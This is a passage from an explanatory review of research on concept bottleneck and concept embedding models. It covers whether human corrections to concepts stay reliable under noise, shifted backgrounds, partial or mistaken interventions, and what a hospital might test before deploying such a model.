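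With all five known digits corrected, MixCEM was about 31 points above the CEM, 7 above IntCEM and 3 above ProbCBM. The 31-point lead overstates the benefit under shift, because the researchers found it very difficult to get a CEM to perform well on this task at all. The 3-point lead is a fairer measure of what MixCEM adds, because ProbCBM already has a safe fallback.

TravelingBirds, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, tests for a different problem. It pastes the CUB birds onto new backgrounds that are tied to the species during training but change at test time. For example, a yellow-headed blackbird might always appear on an aircraft carrier in training and then in a sauna in the test. A model that has learned to rely on the aircraft carrier will fail, even though the bird is clearly visible.

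On the incomplete version, MixCEM was the most accurate model both before and after corrections. With every concept corrected, it beat IntCEM by more than 10 points on the changed backgrounds. On the complete version, ProbCBM, the vanilla CBM and the Hybrid CBM all did better than MixCEM before any correction. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that constant concept representations make a model less likely to rely on the background, because birds with and without the misleading background must share a representation. This could explain the results for ProbCBM and the vanilla CBM, but not for the Hybrid CBM, whose extra numbers can carry information about the background.

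These results are useful because MixCEM's gate wouldn't obviously close on a sharp picture of a bird in a sauna, since the model may be quite certain about the bird's bill and breast. Corrections still work well, which, like the ablation results, points to the third training term rather than the gate as the reason. However, this experiment didn't measure how far the gates closed.

### Choosing which concepts to correct

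Correcting concepts in random order is a cautious test, since a person with limited time would want to start with the most informative ones. The researchers combined MixCEM with IntCEM's training method to get MixIntCEM, which learns a policy for choosing the next concept to correct.

MixIntCEM, which adds a learned policy for choosing corrections to MixCEM, was tested only on the CUB-based tasks and without extra tuning. The learned policy raised accuracy much faster than random corrections did, on both complete and incomplete concept sets, and gave the best intervention curves of any model on shifted images. On clean images with complete concept sets, IntCEM with its own policy was sometimes better. When corrections came in random order, MixIntCEM performed almost exactly like MixCEM, so learning the policy did not reduce robustness. The random-order results therefore probably understate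 how accurate MixCEM's design can be for a fixed number of corrections.

### How far the tests resemble real use

MixCEM makes concept corrections more effective on noisy images, but it does not make the model reliable without them. On noisy CUB-Incomplete images, it identified the species correctly only 11.61% of the time before any correction, though this was the best score in the comparison. After corrections to 60% of the concept groups, it still misidentified nearly a third of the birds.

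In their conference abstract, the researchers say that MixCEM significantly improves accuracy on shifted images "in the presence and absence of interventions". The claim about accuracy without interventions is weak for salt-and-pepper noise. Without corrections, MixCEM led on noisy images in only two of the six main tasks, both bird tasks. On AwA2-Incomplete, four leaky competitors beat it, including the CEM. It had a more useful lead under lighter noise on CUB-Incomplete, with 29.69% accuracy to the CEM's 24.08%, but at noise levels above 10% its uncorrected accuracy was about the same as that of the other models.

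The corrections were also unusually informative. Because the CUB and AwA2 concepts describe species rather than individual photographs, a "true" value can describe something not visible in the image. If a bird's tail is behind a branch, the simulated expert still supplies the tail pattern typical of its species. A real birdwatcher could do that only by recognising the species first, and would then hardly need the model. With a complete concept set, the corrections nearly determine the label, which is why so many models approach 100% accuracy. Even the 22 concepts in CUB-Incomplete are enough to identify most of the 200 species.

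This doesn't undermine the comparison between models, since they all received the same corrections. The CEM's failure is more striking given how much information the corrections contain. But it means the accuracy figures can't be used to predict how much a radiologist, for example, would gain by correcting concepts on a poor scan.

A simulated expert made all the corrections in the study, and it never misread an image or said "I can't tell". The curves also average over many images, so they can rise even if some predictions get worse. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) found that correcting only some concepts can worsen predictions.

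The comparison also omits a simple alternative: using a CEM for clean images and, for badly degraded ones, a concept-only classifier with concepts entered by the user. On noisy bird images with all concepts corrected, the concept-only network scores 87.56%, less than 3 points behind MixCEM. This alternative would do worse when the user can supply only a few concepts, and a person or program would have to decide which images are too degraded to use. Including it would still have shown how much of the benefit comes from combining image and concept information in one network.

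### Support from other studies

An independent study also found the problem that MixCEM addresses. In *V-CEM*, De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025) tested corrections on inputs mixed with random Gaussian noise in image and text tasks. A CEM responded very little to corrections on these inputs, while a vanilla CBM remained responsive. Only one of the five researchers had worked on the original CEM, and none took part in the MixCEM study.

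Their remedy is related to MixCEM but stricter. Training draws each concept's vector towards one of two constants, and a correction replaces the vector with the matching constant, on both clean and noisy images. They report that the model matches the CEM's accuracy on familiar inputs and responds to corrections about as well as a vanilla CBM on noisy ones. They did not include a direct comparison with MixCEM, which would show whether it is worth keeping part of the leak after a correction.

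Later studies haven't filled this gap. De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, reused the incomplete versions of CUB and AwA2 and tested corrections on mildly noisy inputs. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* used the same two incomplete tasks. Espinosa Zarlenga is a co-author of both papers, and both compare their methods with the CEM but not with MixCEM. More than one team has therefore found evidence that the CEM is vulnerable, but only the team that designed MixCEM has provided evidence that it fixes the problem.

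Results for one kind of concept model may not carry over to another task or another kind of shift. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) describes earlier research on the robustness of concept bottlenecks as mixed and sometimes contradictory. In its own experiments, a bottleneck changed where a model was sensitive to disturbances but did not make it robust in general. MixCEM's uneven results across birds, animals, faces and small objects fit that pattern. A replication on real shifts, such as scans from a new hospital with concepts radiologists annotated for each image, would be more informative than another test with artificial noise.

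## Can people rely on corrections to concept models in practice?

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues motivate their work with the example of a noisy X-ray that a radiologist can still read and use to correct a few concepts.

Noise can cause even a model free of leakage poisoning to fail in two ways. It may hide a bone spur from the radiologist as well as from the model, so nobody can supply the correction. And if the concept set is incomplete, correct concept values can't replace all the information the noise destroyed. With every concept corrected, MixCEM was still about six points less accurate on noisy CUB-Incomplete images than on clean ones.

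Researchers also disagree about something more basic, which is whether a model that people are meant to correct should contain leaked information at all.

### The case for removing leakage

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* gives an example from cancer diagnosis. A tumour's grade describes how aggressive it looks under a microscope, and its stage describes how far the cancer has spread. The two are correlated, so a model may store information about stage in its representation of grade. A doctor who corrects the grade might then unknowingly change the information about stage that the model uses.

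Ordinary accuracy figures may not reveal the problem. The same researchers trained two CBMs on computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes, varying only how heavily training penalised concept errors. Both models predicted the concepts and the labels perfectly. When the researchers set every concept to its true value, one model still predicted every label correctly, but the other's label accuracy fell by 67 percentage points. The corrections had erased leaked information that the second model's label predictor depended on.

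The researchers judged CEMs most harshly, calling them uninterpretable. A CEM's vectors contained extra information about the label at every setting they tried, and stronger training on the concepts increased the information each vector held about other concepts. If a concept set is incomplete and nobody can annotate more concepts, they advise concluding that the dataset doesn't suit a concept-based approach. They mention side channels as a possible solution, but warn that a model can start to rely on them and become a black box.

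Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective. It rewards each part of the bottleneck for predicting its concept but doesn't stop that part from holding other information. They add a penalty that pulls the number for each yes-or-no concept towards a fixed target, +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. This discourages the number from varying between images for any other reason.

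On bird photographs with some of the concepts withheld, the strongest penalty lowered accuracy from 77.6% for an ordinary CBM to 73.5%. On a task with coloured shapes, where the concepts are poor predictors of the label, accuracy fell from 100% to 30.1%. Almudévar and colleagues see such a drop as a sign that the model relies less on unexplained information, not as a fault. A mild penalty did not lower the bird model's accuracy, and models with mild and medium penalties responded best to corrections in their comparison.

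In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) penalised the information that concepts carry about the image, and found that accuracy often improved. On CUB, IntCEM's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 77.8%. Accuracy also climbed steadily as they corrected more concepts, whereas the accuracy of a CBM trained without the penalty dipped partway through.

Their penalty reduced leakage by a much smaller proportion when concepts were missing. With the full concept set, it lowered one CBM's leakage score from 4.7 to 2.0. After the researchers removed the most informative half of the concepts, it lowered the score only from 16.3 to 13.2. The score is a rough measure, since *Leakage and Interpretability* found it well above zero for models that cannot leak.

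Limiting leakage therefore seems to reduce accuracy only slightly when the concepts cover the task, but it can reduce accuracy a lot when they don't. The argument for keeping some leakage starts from this second case.

### The case for benign leakage

In his June 2026 position paper, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that accurate models need some leakage because concept sets are usually incomplete. He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Both assume that each concept's representation divides into a part that a correction changes, $\bar{C}_i$, and a remainder, $R_i$.

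The first condition is sufficiency. Together, the remainders $R$ must hold everything the image $X$ can add about the label $Y$ once the concepts $C$ are known:

$$I(Y;R\mid C)\approx I(Y;X\mid C).$$

Here $I(A;B\mid C)$ is the amount that $B$ tells us about $A$ if we already know $C$. The second condition is localisation, which requires the part that a correction changes to carry what the concept itself contributes to the label:

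$$I(Y;\bar{C}_i\mid R_i,\hat{C}_{-i})\approx I(Y;C_i\mid C_{-i}).$$

The subscript $-i$ means "all the other concepts", and $\hat{C}$ stands for the model's representations of them. In the earlier example of ravens and crows, size belongs in the part that a birdwatcher can change, and tail shape belongs in the remainder.

To encourage both properties, Espinosa Zarlenga generalised MixCEM's third loss term. Like that term, his all-concepts loss penalises wrong labels after every concept is set to its true value, but it leaves the leaked values in place. He proves that minimising this loss achieves sufficiency if corrections change only the concept parts and the label predictor is flexible enough.

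He has no such proof for localisation, but he argues that neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and that using a corrected value where it already sits is simpler than storing the concept again elsewhere. In support, he took an ordinary network with no concept training, chose 22 of its internal units and applied the loss as if they were concepts. Corrections to those units became effective, and the units came to predict the matching concepts with an average ROC-AUC of about 81%.

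His main example is a Hybrid CBM trained on CUB-Incomplete, with 500 unlabelled numbers beside its 22 concepts. Correcting concepts didn't raise this model's accuracy when it was trained without the new loss, but worked well when the loss was added. With the loss, the model was 73.31% accurate before any correction, compared with 47.61% for a CBM with minimal leakage, whose label predictor had trained on true concepts. The two models predicted concepts almost equally well, with ROC-AUCs of 93.65% and 93.90%.

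Espinosa Zarlenga also compared how the two label predictors weigh the concepts. For each species he listed the five largest weights in each model, and on average 4.31 of the five matched. For two low-leakage models trained from different starting points, the average was 4.45. He takes this as a strong indication that the leaky model uses concepts in much the same way. But the comparison leaves out the other 517 weights for each species, and many small weights on leaked values could together outweigh five large ones.

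People disagree partly because they want different things from the concepts. An auditor may want to work out the prediction from the concept scores alone, which the Hybrid CBM doesn't allow. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when concepts are missing, a non-leaky model can also give only a partial explanation, and its predictions are far worse. This is a good reply to someone who wants to steer the model, but a weaker one to someone who has to check its reasoning. The two sides differ less on design than their papers' titles suggest. Almudévar and colleagues propose, as future work, giving the missing information its own variable to keep it out of the concept variables, which is nearly the division that benign leakage requires.

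The defence of leakage doesn't cover unfamiliar inputs. Espinosa Zarlenga cites the 2025 study and lists the failure of corrections under distribution shift among the safety concerns about leakage, but he doesn't try to rebut those concerns. There is little reason to expect the all-concepts loss to prevent this failure, because it trains the label predictor on familiar images with the leaked values present, so the predictor learns to rely on them. Leakage poisoning was severe in a Hybrid CBM with only 50 such values, and one with 500 could be at least as vulnerable.

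### When a true correction makes the answer worse

Verghese and colleagues then showed that benign leakage, as defined, doesn't guarantee that corrections help, even on familiar images. Their paper's co-authors include Espinosa Zarlenga and Christopher Banerji, a senior author of *Leakage and Interpretability*.

They prove it by constructing an example, which is easier to follow as an invented medical case. A model scores the severity of an injury from an X-ray. A bone spur, which is an annotated concept, adds 1 point, and a fracture, which nobody annotated, adds 10. The leaked value records whether the fracture and the *predicted* bone spur are both present or both absent, rather than recording the fracture directly.

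Suppose a patient has both a spur and a fracture, so the true score is 11. The model wrongly predicts no spur, and its leaked value is "different" because there is a fracture. From "no spur" and "different", the label predictor correctly infers a fracture and outputs 10, which is off by 1. The radiologist then corrects the spur to "present", but the leaked value is still "different", so the label predictor infers no fracture and outputs 1, which is off by 10.

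In the general version, the fracture adds $b$ points and the model gets the concept wrong with probability $p$. Correcting the concept raises the average squared error from $p$ to $b^2p$. Localisation holds exactly, and sufficiency can be made as close to exact as desired by making $p$ small enough. Since $b$ can be any size, there is no limit to how much the correction can increase the error.

The theorem shows that the two conditions don't guarantee that a correction will help, but it doesn't show that training with the all-concepts loss fails. In the example, the correction makes the errors larger, but the same cases are wrong before and after it, so the share of exactly right predictions doesn't change. The example's label predictor also suits only uncorrected inputs, and the all-concepts loss would penalise its mistake.

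Verghese and colleagues tested how corrections affect the loss on CUB. They drew up 80 sets of 50 concepts, using annotations that describe individual photographs rather than whole species. For each set they trained three Hybrid CBMs, then corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. They counted an order as harmful if, at any point before the last correction, the average loss on the test images was higher than with no corrections.

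| Training | Harmful orders | Largest rise in loss along the way | Change in loss after all corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-concepts loss | 91.2% | 0.0054 | −0.0019 |
| All-concepts and monotonic losses | 51.4% | 0.0004 | not stated |

Without either loss, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198. Adding the all-concepts loss fixed this, but most sequences of corrections leading up to all 50 were still harmful. This matters because few users will check all 50 concepts, so most will stop partway.

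The researchers therefore added a monotonic loss. During training, they pick a random set $S$ of already corrected concepts, correct one more concept $i$, and penalise the model if its label loss $\ell$ goes up:

$$\max\big(0,\;\ell_{S\cup\{i\}}-\ell_S\big).$$

A model that ignored corrections would avoid this penalty, so the all-concepts loss is still needed to make corrections useful. Adding the monotonic loss barely changed accuracy, from 78.21% to 78.11%.

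The 91.2% figure measures how common the harm was, not how severe, because the researchers counted any rise above 0.00000001. Even the largest average rise under the all-concepts loss, 0.0054, is equivalent to the probability of the right species falling from 50% to about 49.7%. But this is an average over all the test images, so some individual predictions may have become much worse.

The cause differs from that of leakage poisoning, in which an unfamiliar image distorts the leaked values themselves. Verghese and colleagues used familiar images, but correcting a concept created an unusual combination inside the model, because the leaked values still matched the old prediction. Unusual combinations can also arise when the concept set is complete. If someone corrects a bird's breast colour but not its closely related underparts colour, the label predictor may receive a pair of values that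 did not occur in training.

The two problems are likely to occur together in practice. A radiologist with a noisy scan will correct the concepts that are still readable and leave the rest, so shifted images will often get partial corrections. The monotonic loss might help in these cases, but Verghese and colleagues didn't test it on shifted images.

*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* deals with the mismatch more directly, because correcting a concept in its model also updates the leaked values that vary with that concept. If a leaked value's covariance with the concept is half the concept's variance, then raising the concept's score by 2 raises the leaked value's expected score by 1. On CUB-Incomplete, the model was 68.20% accurate before any corrections and above 90% accurate after the researchers corrected every concept. It beat the CEM when they corrected only a few concepts,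 which is the more realistic case.

This model also needs the all-concepts loss. When the researchers gave it 500 leaked variables and left out the loss, corrections had almost no effect on accuracy. With the loss, it responded to corrections about as well with 500 variables as with 20.

Its design might also limit leakage poisoning, because the model converts every leaked value to 0 or 1 before predicting the label. Noise could still flip those values, but it couldn't make one five times larger than normal. But the model also computes the covariances from the image, so a distorted image could lead to the wrong update. The main experiments used familiar images and true corrections, so they don't settle either possibility.

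### When the expert is wrong

Real experts, unlike the simulated ones in these experiments, misread images, and they will make more mistakes on the noisy scans where the model most needs correction.

If a birdwatcher is right about each concept 95% of the time and the mistakes are independent, all 22 concepts in CUB-Incomplete will be right for only about 32% of birds. On clear photographs, a birdwatcher with this accuracy could make the concepts slightly worse by overwriting every prediction, because the models that Almudévar and colleagues tested predicted around 96% of bird concepts correctly. Corrections help only where the person is more reliable than the model, which will vary by concept and by image.

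Protecting a concept model against wrong corrections conflicts with protecting it against leakage poisoning. Leaked information that persists after a correction helps a CEM withstand a few mistaken corrections but undermines true ones on noisy images. A model that falls back on the person's answers when the image is unfamiliar has less other information to counteract a wrong answer. Bounded intervenability doesn't cover wrong corrections, since its guarantee applies only to true concept values.

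There is little direct evidence on this. Galliamov and colleagues replaced some bird concepts with random ones, and average accuracy along the intervention curve fell from 54.4% to 32.1% when they replaced 64 of them. With one version of their penalty, it fell from 65.6% to 30.5%, so the model that gained more from good concepts also lost more when they were replaced. But they designed this experiment to measure the quality of a concept set, and random values don't closely resemble a radiologist's mistakes, which tend to involve concepts that are hard to see.

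Another approach is to use models that learn when to defer a concept to an expert. Verghese and colleagues cite work on this by Andrea Pugnana and others, including Espinosa Zarlenga, in which the expert may be inaccurate. Such a model would have to learn how reliable the expert is, and that estimate could be wrong on a new kind of image.

### What to test before deployment

Before using a concept model, a hospital would need to know how complete the model's concepts are. *Leakage and Interpretability* recommends training several classifiers on the true concepts alone. If even the flexible classifiers are much less accurate than an ordinary image network, the concepts are missing information, and the hospital must either accept lower accuracy or use a model that leaks.

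If the model leaks, the hospital should test it on the shifts it expects, such as scans from another machine or from patients who moved during the scan. Radiologists should annotate the degraded scans directly and be allowed to answer "can't tell". Copying annotations from clean versions would hide the cases in which radiologists can't read the degraded scans either.

The test should then replay the radiologists' actual answers, including the mistakes, in the order they gave them, and stop where they stopped. Random orders are a weak substitute, and Verghese and colleagues list their use of random orders in training as a limitation. The hospital should measure average accuracy and also count the diagnoses that changed from right to wrong after a correction.

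These conditions need testing together. A model might work on noisy scans when every concept is corrected, and on clean scans when only some are, yet still fail on a noisy scan with two corrections, one of them wrong.

The hospital could judge whether the model is worth having by comparing it with a concept-only classifier given the radiologists' answers, and with the radiologists' own diagnoses made without the model. If the classifier does better on degraded scans, the hospital could use it for those. A radiologist who can read enough concepts from a poor scan to correct the model may already be able to make the diagnosis.
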